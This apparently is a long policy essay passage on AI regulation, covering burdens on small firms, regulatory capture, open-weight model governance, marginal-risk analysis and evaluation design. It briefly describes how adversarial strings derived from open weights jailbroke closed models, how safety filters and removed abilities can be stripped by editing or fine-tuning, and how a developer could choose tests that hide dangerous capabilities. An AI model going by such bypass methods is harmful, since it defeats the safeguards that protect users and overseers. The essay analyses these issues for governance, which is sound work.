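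Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising, video hosting and visitor counts. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018, using a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the average number of suppliers per site had fallen by 15%. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share.

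Fixed costs may not explain this result, because the websites chose to drop the small suppliers. A site that shares personal data with a supplier takes on some legal risk, and a large supplier may look safer. A hospital choosing a chatbot could reason the same way, and exempting a small AI developer from every legal duty might not reassure the hospital.

By the end of 2018, the number of ties and concentration had both returned to their pre-law levels. Only advertising, the category regulators watched most closely, was still more concentrated, by 6.3%. Sites may have relaxed because regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. The use of suppliers had also been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group, so they put more trust in the short-run figures. Three-quarters of the drop in ties came within two days of the deadline, which is hard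 to explain except by the law.

*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose. Most suppliers lost market share, while Google gained. Even websites that served audiences outside the EU and were not bound by the law reduced their connections to suppliers.

Venture investment in Europe also fell after the GDPR. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared young European technology firms with American ones before and after the law. A press release on PR Newswire gives the paper's estimates as 26.1% fewer deals a month in the EU and 33.8% less money per deal. The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture*, reports the largest losses among firms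 that were newer, relied on data or sold to consumers.

This method can overstate Europe's loss if investors moved their money to America. Suppose each region had 100 deals and the law moved 10 of Europe's to America. Europe would have lost 10% of its deals, but with 90 deals to America's 110, it would have fallen 18% relative to America. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that American investors did fewer European deals after the law took effect, so some of the money may well have stayed in America.

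The GDPR studies support the claim about unintended burdens fairly well for a broad law with heavy fines and uncertain requirements. They are weaker evidence about laws that cover only a handful of frontier developers. California's advisers have recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, which would be closer to the GDPR, at least in whom they cover.

### Firms that build on someone else's model

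Most small AI firms do not train large models. Lark, an imaginary company of twelve people, sells software that uses a large developer's model to rank job applications. A law on frontier developers places no duties on Lark, but a law on the use of AI in hiring requires it to show that its rankings are unbiased, even though it has never seen the model's training data. A rejected applicant who sues will probably sue Lark or the employer first, and Lark's contract may not let it recover its losses from the developer.

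Leaving all the testing to firms like Lark wastes money. If 1,000 of them each spend $50,000 checking the same model for the same weakness, they spend $50 million in total. The developer could run a much more thorough test for $1 million and give them all the results. But only Lark knows how employers use its rankings, so it still has to test for problems that arise from that use.

Lark could also legally count as a developer if it modified the model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, far beyond Lark's means. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* considers a stricter threshold of 15% and argues that it would still spare individuals,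 small organisations and research centres.

### Stigler's theory of capture

The claim that large firms want regulation goes back to Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it mainly serves their interests. The state can force people to do things, which no company can, and an industry can use that power to raise its profits.

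Stigler thought that an industry with political influence would generally prefer limits on new competitors to cash subsidies. If the government subsidises every oil refinery, new refineries open to collect the subsidy and the existing owners' share shrinks, whereas a licensing rule keeps newcomers out. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

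Consumers outnumber producers, but they rarely organise. Suppose a rule costs 100 million people $1 each and brings five companies $20 million each. No consumer will hire a lobbyist to save $1, while each company could spend millions on lobbying and still gain. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups find it easier to act together.

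A handful of frontier developers lobbying for licences would fit Stigler's theory well, but it would fit less well with his observation that small firms often have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refiners quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest 3.8%. The exemptions for small developers in recent AI laws follow the same pattern.

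Economists have since softened the theory. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Sam Peltzman's view that rules can improve safety overall and still reduce competition. Drug testing costs small innovators more than it costs established manufacturers, and the 2010 American banking reforms led many small banks to close. So if an AI law drives out small firms, that alone does not prove that large firms captured it or that it was a mistake.

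### Altman and Marcus answer Senator Welch

At the May 2023 Senate hearing, Peter Welch of Vermont said that Congress could not keep up with technology and needed an agency, and he asked the witnesses what could go wrong with one. In Hendrix's transcript, Altman warned that an agency could put a burden on small companies that they could not handle but OpenAI could. He said that "the regulatory pressure should be on us" and on Google and the few others in the lead.

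Marcus agreed and named regulatory capture as another danger. He described a system that looked like action but achieved little, in which "we just keep out the little players" because only big companies could bear the burden. Senator Blumenthal then warned that rules can help big firms grow bigger and shut out competitors.

Altman's proposal put the burden on the firms already in the market, the opposite of what Stigler's theory predicts. But it would protect small firms only while they stayed behind. A start-up that trained ordinary models would need no licence, but it would also be no threat to OpenAI at the frontier. If it tried to catch up, it would cross the threshold and might face the six-month wait described above. Altman told Senator Booker that having few companies at the leading edge had dangers but also benefits, because there were fewer to watch. The licence would make it harder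 to challenge the leaders even if both men were sincere.

### The accusations of 2023

On 29 October 2023, three days before the Bletchley summit, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, posted on X that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture of the industry. According to DailyAI, which reproduced the post, he feared that regulation would destroy open-source AI and leave a few companies in control of what people see online. He also accused scientists who had warned about AI, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, of giving the lobbyists ammunition.

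Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that large companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, had compared a licence to train a model with a licence to write code, and expected licensing to concentrate power. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI made a milder argument in *Advocating for Open Models in AI Oversight*, published on the day of the May hearing, telling senators that open models would foster competition and make AI easier to scrutinise.

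NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim* reported that Hassabis denied seeking regulatory capture. Altman had written soon after the May hearing that capture was bad and that rules should exempt models below a threshold. Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. His departure is evidence against the idea that big companies invented the fear, though a company can still exploit a fear that others sincerely hold.

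The accusers had interests too, since Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI all depended on open models. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues cite accusations of capture that seem to serve the accuser's own interests, including statements by LeCun and Delangue and the Senate testimony of Altman, Marcus and Montgomery.

### What the companies asked for

For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used freedom of information requests to find out what OpenAI had told European officials in private. Three of its staff met European Commission officials in June 2022. That September the company sent officials a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. That label would have brought strict duties on transparency and human oversight. OpenAI also opposed an amendment that could have classed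 ChatGPT and the company's image generator as high-risk, and asked for exceptions for some uses in schools and hiring.

The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include the amendment, and it placed a shorter list of duties on developers of powerful general-purpose models. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had written the paper at officials' request and that it supported the EU's aims. The documents do not prove that OpenAI's lobbying changed the text, because Google and Microsoft had also pressed for lighter duties on large AI providers. Both companies wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that used AI for high-risk purposes, so firms like Lark would have carried more of the burden.

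OpenAI wanted fewer duties for itself, and none of this resembles a campaign for barriers against newcomers. Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the campaign group Access Now, told Perrigo that OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it but refused when they proposed making its own safety measures a legal minimum.

The fight over California's SB 1047 in 2024 was a more direct test of whether large firms wanted regulation in order to exclude rivals. The amended bill's $100 million threshold would have imposed requirements on newcomers just as they began to challenge the leaders. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, and OpenAI said that such rules should come from Congress. Anthropic asked for amendments, obtained many of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Companies trying to exclude rivals would be unlikely to have fought this bill so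 hard, though the three opponents may have wanted a barrier that exposed them to fewer lawsuits.

Altman abandoned the licensing idea. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025).

This record suggests that weak rules were a greater danger than rules that shut out competitors. Wei and colleagues reached a similar view after interviewing 17 policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed using rules to affect competition, and one of those thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The sample was small and excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees did not think that companies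 had already captured American AI policy.

By 2026 the evidence was more mixed. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the richest AI companies as lobbying hardest for regulation. They had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that start-ups lacked for getting through a complex certification process. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that Amodei called that month for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and copying techniques that help China build open-weight models.

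Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. David Sacks said that extra scrutiny of such models could amount to regulatory capture. The accusation fits this case much better than it fit OpenAI's European lobbying, because both companies sell closed models and the extra scrutiny would fall mostly on their competitors. Their commercial interest is a reason to check the warnings against independent evidence, but it doesn't make them false.

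Other industry money went to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation. Its founding backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The industry was therefore lobbying on both sides in 2026, and to some extent people at OpenAI were too.

### Self-regulation favours incumbents too

When there is no law, the largest AI companies write most of the norms, which is a problem for the view, held by some people who fear capture, that government should leave the industry to regulate itself. One expert told Wei and colleagues that voluntary promises such as Anthropic's scaling policy and the White House commitments "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer said that a large company may ask lawmakers to turn its existing practices into law, so that it has little new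 to pay for while its competitors must catch up.

Regulatory capture can happen without corruption, because officials who know little about frontier models have to ask the people who build them. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a group affiliated with Leading the Future, said in Semafor's *Debatable* that it was a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI while keeping its builders at arm's length. He has a point, but officials need not consult mainly the industry's largest firms, as the White House did over its testing framework.

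In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he spent months briefing the Trump administration, other laboratory heads and European officials before publishing the plan. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a post on the forum LessWrong, endorses the analyst Peter Wildeford's objection that such a body is at heightened risk of capture. The post argues that an AI version would need a government agency above it, just as the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA.

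A small developer has fewer ways to contest an industry standard than a government rule. When an agency proposes a rule, it usually has to publish the text and take comments, and a firm can challenge the result in court. An industry body can set its standards in a private meeting. If customers treat those standards as a sign of safety, a small firm that fails to meet them may lose business, much as small suppliers did after the GDPR. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to require open procedures and independent advice, but it does little to justify choosing self-regulation over law.

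### Lightening the load on small firms

Exemptions are the most direct remedy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes thresholds as a common way to spare some organisations from burdensome compliance. A revenue threshold also limits the share of revenue that a fixed cost can take. SB 53's heaviest duties start at $500 million of revenue, so a duty that cost $2 million a year would take at most 0.4% of a covered firm's revenue. A compute threshold doesn't limit that share, because a company can train a large model before it has earned anything. The drawback of any exemption is that a small firm's model may be dangerous.

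Smaller fines can help small firms without removing any of their duties. For most breaches of the AI Act, the maximum fine is a fixed sum or a percentage of revenue, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A small firm with revenue of €10 million that used AI in a banned way could therefore be fined at most €700,000, rather than €35 million. This reduces the maximum penalty for an honest mistake, but a small firm still has to find out what the law requires.

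Lawmakers can also phase duties in, giving small firms an extra year or two. By then the large firms will have published their frameworks and regulators will have answered the first questions, so small firms can copy what worked. A delay makes sense for documents and audits, but much less for reporting a serious incident, which a small firm can do by email and which matters just as much in the law's first month as it does later.

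Public testing shifts a fixed cost from the firm to the taxpayer. If a government laboratory tested 40 small developers' models a year at $500,000 each, it would spend $20 million a year, and no developer would have to hire its own specialists in biological weapons. Unlike an exemption, public testing would also give a hospital some reason to trust an unfamiliar supplier. But the laboratory would need enough staff to test quickly, because long delays hurt newcomers with no other product most.

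Publishing free guidance is the least expensive way for a regulator to help small firms comply. It can provide a sample safety framework, a one-page incident form and plain answers to common questions, so that small firms don't each have to pay a lawyer to write the same documents. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* expects developers to go further and use software to check whether their systems comply. If the regulator asks large companies to draft the sample framework, however, they may write it for firms with a security team and a legal department, which a small firm does not have. Officials could find such problems by having a few small developers try the draft before it is published.

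## Open-source and open-weight models

The main problem that safety rules pose for open-source projects is that many rules assume a developer still controls its model after release. A developer of any size gives up that control when it publishes the model's weights. Free guidance and public testing would help a small AI company, but they would not solve this problem.

A developer's size did not determine whether it released its models openly. Meta published Llama 2, while many start-ups kept their models on their own servers. According to EleutherAI's July 2023 paper *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, individuals owned nine of the 20 most popular generative AI projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, academic organisations and start-ups owned another nine, and large technology companies owned two. An exemption for small firms would not have covered Llama 2, and an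 exemption for open models would have covered it but not a start-up's closed models.

### Degrees of openness

Developers use the word "open" for several kinds of release. The table simplifies a scale by the AI researcher Irene Solaiman, which *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reproduces.

| Release | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
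| Private | Nothing | DeepMind's Chinchilla |
| Hosted | Answers from a model on the developer's servers | GPT-4, Claude 2 |
| Gated download | The weights, if the developer approves their application | Meta's first LLaMA, before the leak |
| Open weights | The weights, often under a licence with restrictions | Llama 2 |
| Fully open | The weights, the code and the training data | EleutherAI's Pythia |

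Meta called Llama 2 open source, but its licence excluded commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users and barred everyone from using the model's outputs to train other language models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, criticised the label as misleading. *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, August 2023) found that "open" was often more of a marketing term than a technical one.

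Developers still use the label loosely. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the information about training data that the initiative's definition requires. Some developers release only part of their data. NVIDIA, for example, releases much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models (Lambert, *Open Language Models*, 2026).

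Without the training data, it is harder to find out why a model behaves as it does. In 2022 a reporter investigated Lensa, an app that turned photos of women into sexualised pictures. Lensa used an open image model whose training data was also public, so the reporter could find specific images in the data that encouraged this behaviour. Misusing a model requires only the weights, so a developer that publishes them but keeps the data secret creates most of the risk of openness and only some of the benefit.

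### What a developer can do after release

The developer of a closed model can search its logs for signs of misuse. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, name three places where people run open models: their own computers, rented general-purpose servers, and services that specialise in hosting models. By default, an open model's developer cannot see how it is used in any of them. But a specialised host knows which models it runs, so it could monitor them for misuse, either by agreement with the developer or because the law required it.

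Monitoring by hosts would work best for the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run them and most users have to rent it or go through a host. A small model can run on a laptop, where nobody else can see what it is doing. Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, which would fill 19 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

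Nobody can recall published weights, so an open developer that finds a flaw can do little more than delete the official download and publish a repaired version. Seger and colleagues point out that people who want to exploit the flaw have every reason not to install the repair. California's SB 1047 avoided the recall problem by requiring developers to shut down only the copies they controlled. Open developers could therefore meet the requirement, but it did almost nothing about open models.

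Open projects can report incidents more easily than they can detect them, because they have no logs to search but can pass on what users, hosts and journalists tell them. They could therefore comply with a law that requires a report within 72 hours of learning of an incident, but not with one that expects them to detect every incident. A reporting law also needs someone to be responsible for sending the report. EleutherAI was a group of volunteers for nearly three years before it became a legal entity, and during that time an official would have had no organisation to fine.

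The hardest question is how far developers should be responsible for changes that others make to their models after release. Anyone could remove the safety filter from the image model Stable Diffusion by deleting a single line of code. Users can also fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) to restore abilities that the developer had removed. If the law held the original developer responsible for every such change, no careful company would publish weights, but if it held the developer responsible for none, the developer could publish a model knowing that its safeguards could quickly be removed. A reasonable middle course is to hold developers responsible for changes they could have foreseen. Seger and colleagues want risk assessments to cover fine-tuning, and a developer can do that by trying to remove its own safeguards before release.

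Releasing one model's weights can also weaken the safeguards of others. Researchers used the weights of Llama 2 and another open model, Vicuna, to generate strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers had never seen.

### The 2023 case for openness

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made the most sweeping argument against controls on development. His essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) began as a critique of the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will be safe in every use, just as nobody can for a computer or a pen. A regulator that insists on safety would therefore let the public use powerful models only through a narrow service such as ChatGPT, while the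 companies behind the service kept the full model, which is far more useful. If AI becomes as powerful as its makers predict, he warns, those companies could become more powerful than states, and everyone else would try to steal their models or get jobs that give access to them.

Howard argued that strict rules on AI development would be unnecessary but do limited damage if progress stalls, and would concentrate enormous power in a few hands if it doesn't. Supporters of licensing usually treat the technology's danger as their strongest point, but Howard used it as an argument against licensing. He preferred to regulate risky uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect that infrastructure directly, for instance by securing machines that print DNA.

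His worry about power is serious, and licensing does not fully resolve it. But publishing weights spreads power less evenly than he suggests, because most people cannot afford the machines needed to run the strongest open models. He also wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, since a model does nothing until someone uses it. By 2026 unreleased models had hacked websites during tests, so that claim no longer holds unless testing counts as use. His belief that most people would use full access to protect each other depends on defence being about as easy as attack. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, returned to the argument about power, warning of a "digital feudalism" in which people cannot inspect or change the services they rely on.

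The July paper on the AI Act was much more practical. EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, LAION and Open Future signed it while European legislators were still negotiating. They accepted that AI needed regulation, and objected to particular duties in the Parliament's draft that a volunteer project could not carry out:

| Duty in the draft | Why an open project would struggle |
|---|---|
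| Run a quality management system | It needs a final product to aim at and staff who know the law |
| Involve independent experts | The project might have to hire auditors, although anyone can already examine the model |
| Log the energy and computing used | Only the owner of the computers can measure it accurately |
| Keep documents for ten years | The group may have dissolved by then |

The third duty was awkward for projects like BigScience, which trained an open language model called BLOOM. More than 1,200 researchers took part, and they used a public supercomputer in France that none of them controlled.

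The signatories proposed two tiers of rules. Every foundation model in service or on the market would have to meet basic requirements on transparency, data, documentation and risk assessment. Heavier duties would apply only to models that a company deployed commercially or that passed a threshold set by the EU's AI Office. Sharing components in a public repository would not count as putting them on the market. The signatories cited two EU proposals on software, under which a manufacturer that builds free code into its product must ensure that the product complies. This works well when a hospital or a bank adopts an open model, but it does nothing about a criminal who downloads one, because no law-abiding manufacturer is involved to ensure compliance.

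In October, shortly before the Bletchley summit, more than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. They admitted that open models carry risks, but said the same was true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called openness "an antidote, not a poison". The signatories disagreed about how developers should release models, which may be why the statement proposes no way to handle a model that turns out to be dangerous. It still had political weight, with signatories including Jean-Noël Barrot, France's digital minister, and three people from Mistral AI. A few weeks later France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding duties on general-purpose models.

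### Why some models might stay closed

Seger and colleagues agreed that open source had so far done far more good than harm. They expected this to change for some highly capable models in the near future, because a release is irreversible and the balance between attack and defence differs from ordinary software. When volunteers find a bug in a web server, they can usually fix it quickly, and most users install the fix. Finding out why a model helps with a dangerous request takes much longer. There may be no clean fix, and the flaw remains in every product already built on the model.

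They also asked whether developers could provide the benefits of openness in other ways. A developer can release a model in stages, give researchers and auditors deeper access than ordinary customers, or let the public help decide how it develops and governs AI. These alternatives are most convincing for safety research on a particular model. They do less for a company that wants to stop depending on its supplier, and nothing for a researcher whom the developer turns away. Kapoor and colleagues add that closed developers regularly retire old models, so outsiders can no longer repeat experiments on them.

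Seger and colleagues did not want to keep any model closed forever. A model too dangerous to publish this year might be safe to publish later, once society has better defences. The length of the delay therefore matters, and it depends on both those defences and what people can already do without the model.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues published a method for answering that last question in February 2024. Marginal risk is the danger that an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. If a chatbot repeats facts about a virus that are on Wikipedia, the marginal risk is close to zero, however alarming the answer looks. The method has six steps, which they applied to the use of AI to find security flaws in software:

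1. **Name the threat and who is behind it.** Hackers, ranging from individuals to states, use a model to search programs for flaws.
2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Attackers already had automatic tools for this, and they need only one flaw to succeed.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Software makers search their own code with the same tools, use several layers of protection and pay outsiders who report flaws.
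4. **Look for evidence of added danger.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open model. A closed developer could watch for such use but would struggle to tell an attacker from a security engineer.
5. **Ask how easily defences could adapt.** Defenders can use AI as well, and they have better access to their own systems.
6. **State the assumptions.** The conclusion holds only if defenders keep access to the best tools and use them, and if better models do not tip the balance sharply towards attackers.

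They concluded that the marginal risk was low. Following the same steps for fake sexual images of real people, they concluded that it was high, because users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, run it on a phone or laptop and avoid any safeguard, and there were already victims.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that only one covered all six. They concluded that most of the studies had not shown an increase in danger, but did not infer that open models were safe. The method leaves out risks that nobody has thought of, and it doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits.

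The sixth step has turned out to be the important one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. Researchers gave the model Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and it turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. This was an experiment and not a crime, but the result undermines the assumption that better models would leave the balance between attackers and defenders roughly as it was. Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw, and cheap automation can exploit it before the fix reaches users.

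### A baseline that moves

Marginal risk depends on what the new model is compared with, and that comparison changes with every release. Suppose each new open model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks is 5 percentage points higher than that of the best open model before it. Every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little. After ten releases, the success rate has risen by 50 points, although no single release looked dangerous.

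How much Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, adds depends heavily on which model it is compared with. It solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, solved 85.7%, so by that comparison Moonshot's release added nothing. But it added almost 48 points over Moonshot's previous model, K3, which had solved only 33.3%.

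A defender of the method can reply that nobody can withdraw DeepSeek's model, so blocking a slightly weaker one would protect hardly anyone. That is correct for a decision about a single release, but a rule that will apply to every developer for years needs a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any open model had the ability in question. Seger and colleagues avoided the problem by writing about "highly capable" models rather than "frontier" ones, since a model that can cause great harm is still dangerous after a better one appears.

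### Europe's partial exemption

The AI Act exempts open models from two of its four basic duties, which are to write technical documentation and to give information to businesses that build on the model. The duties on copyright and training data still apply. To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences that restrict use based on the number of users, so Llama 2's licence would not have qualified.

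The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model poses such a risk because of its training compute. The developer of an open model in this category has the same duties as the developer of a closed one, but not all of those duties suit an open model. Protecting weights against theft makes sense only until the developer publishes them, while testing before release suits open and closed models equally.

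This is close to the two tiers that the open-source groups had asked for in July 2023. Developers of open models can be excused from some paperwork because outsiders can examine the models, but any test that has to happen before the weights are public is still needed.

### The American exemption and the shrinking delay

The voluntary US testing framework of August 2026 goes further because it reportedly leaves out open-weight models altogether. According to Dahlkamp and colleagues, it would focus on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Mozilla reported in September that Washington had debated and rejected a ban.

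The best argument for the exemption is that open models are behind. If officials test every leading closed model, they learn about a dangerous ability before an open model has it, and defenders get time to prepare. How much time depends on the measure:

| Measure | Open-weight models | Delay behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leader | 93 days |
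| Overall ability, 3 December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, the American leader | 177 days |
| Overall ability since January 2026 | The most capable ones, on average | 4 months |
| Hacking and other cyber skills, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, the leader | 6 to 7 months |

The first two figures come from Raschka (2026), who in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each open model's score. Epoch AI calculated the four-month average, and Barry measured the delay in cyber skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The real delays may be longer, because laboratories can have stronger models than those they have released. Public tests may also understate the delay. *How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 benchmarks and put the delay at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests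 with secret questions.

Even the longer delays are short compared with the time it takes to update software in a hospital or a power plant. Anthropic released Fable on 9 June 2026, and three days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to it and one other Anthropic model. On 1 December Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which Raschka found had reached the same overall score as Fable. Anyone can now download a model about as capable overall as one that the government took off the market less than six months earlier. The comparison doesn't show that Ergo is as good at hacking, where open models are further behind. But Amazon can't monitor or switch off downloaded copies of Ergo, as Anthropic could with Fable.

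Moonshot's handling of Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best recent evidence of what an open developer can do voluntarily. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training before publishing the weights on 4 November. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), it did so amid growing fear that more autonomous AI would speed up hacking. Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, which makes the effect easy to measure:

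| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the material removed | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. A model that is very good at programming can apparently work out much of hacking without reading about it, so removing the material helps but cannot keep a strong coding model from being a strong hacking tool. Someone with the weights could also try to restore the missing knowledge through fine-tuning.

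Moonshot chose to accept a lower score on a test where a rival's open model did better, although nothing in the American framework would have called for this. That choice counts in favour of self-regulation, though a competitor that makes no such cuts can cancel most of the benefit. It also shows that an open developer's main opportunity to act is before release, when it can still test the model, change the training or keep the weights private.

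The reported American exemption is therefore backwards, because it excuses open developers from the one safety duty they can perform as well as anyone else. Amazon could have given officials the same 30 days with Ergo that a closed developer can offer. The government cannot count on the same help from Moonshot or DeepSeek, but it can download their weights on the day of release and test them without permission. It would then be too late to stop the model, but officials could still warn the people whose software it can break into.

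## Who tests the models: agencies, companies and independent scientists

Officials and outside scientists need the developer's help to test a closed model before its release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, officials can test it without permission. According to Hendrix's transcript of the May 2023 hearing, Marcus told the senators that government had to be involved, along with technology companies "both big and small" and independent scientists. He wanted scientists to have access to models before wide release, for a safety evaluation like a clinical trial.

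Each party has something the others need. Governments can compel companies to hand over records, and they have secret knowledge about weapons that a good test may require. But they are short of people who understand frontier models, which is why Blumenthal warned that companies would outpace any new agency that lacked scientific expertise. A developer has the model, the computers and the engineers who know its weak points. Altman testified that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. But a developer also earns money by releasing early. Independent scientists can publish unfavorable results without losing sales, if somebody gives them access to the model. Small companies that build on large models also want honest results, but few can afford to run the tests.

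Blumenthal suggested that independent laboratories publish scorecards for AI models, like the nutrition labels on food. He pointed to a test of face recognition software at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for measurement and technical standards. Vendors submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the vendors have not seen and publishes the error rates. Altman called the labels a great idea and wanted companies to publish their own results as well. A language model is much harder to score than face recognition software because it does thousands of jobs instead of one, and many of them have no known right answer.

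### One evaluation in five decisions

A hypothetical developer, Heron, has an unreleased model that might be able to break into company networks. Five decisions affect how far an outsider can trust an evaluation of the model.

1. **Which tests to run.** Suppose ten reasonable tests exist, and two of them would reveal a dangerous ability. If Heron chooses four tests and can guess the results, it can choose four that look harmless. If an outsider picks four at random, the chance of missing both alarming tests is one in three. An outsider who runs all ten misses neither but needs more time.
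2. **What access to give.** If testers get only the version that customers will use, its safeguards may hide what the model can do. With the safeguards off, testers learn what a thief could do with the model, but not how well the safeguards work. They need both versions, and Heron can limit what they find by offering only one.
3. **Who pays.** An evaluator that gets 40% of its income from Heron has a strong reason to be gentle. Public money removes that pressure. But access can work like payment, because an evaluator that depends on Heron's cooperation can lose its work if Heron withdraws it.
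4. **Who sees the results.** Suppose five evaluators test the model, one finds a serious danger, and Heron's contracts let it decide what they publish. The public could then see four reassuring reports, all of them honest, and never learn of the fifth.
5. **Who can act on them.** If only Heron can delay the release, its managers decide how much a bad result matters. A regulator with legal powers can overrule them. Anyone else can only warn people.

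Control over publication can matter more than who paid for an evaluation, although critics usually ask about the payment. A paid evaluator with a firm right to publish may tell the public more than an unpaid one whose findings the developer can delete.

### Three ways to organise testing

| | Company tests, outsiders audit | Public agency tests | Licensed private evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests | The company | The agency | The evaluator, to meet goals that the government sets |
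| Access | Complete for the company, limited by contract for the auditor | Whatever the developer agrees to, unless a law compels more | Whatever the law makes developers provide |
| Who pays | The company | Taxpayers | The company, which has to buy the service |
| Who sees the results first | The company | The agency, which may keep them secret | The evaluator |
| Who can act | The company | The agency, if it has legal powers | The evaluator, with the government behind it |

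Company testing is the quickest to set up because the company already has the engineers and the model. An audit can catch false reporting and careless work, but it is much worse at catching omissions. Heron's auditor could truthfully confirm that the company ran its four tests properly without considering the other six.

A public agency has no client to please and can use classified information, but it depends on its budget and on politicians who may want particular results or none.

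Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, proposed a way round the shortage of public expertise. Gillian Hadfield is the legal scholar who thought in 2023 that it was too early for licensing, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. Their scheme has four steps:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of dangerous answers.
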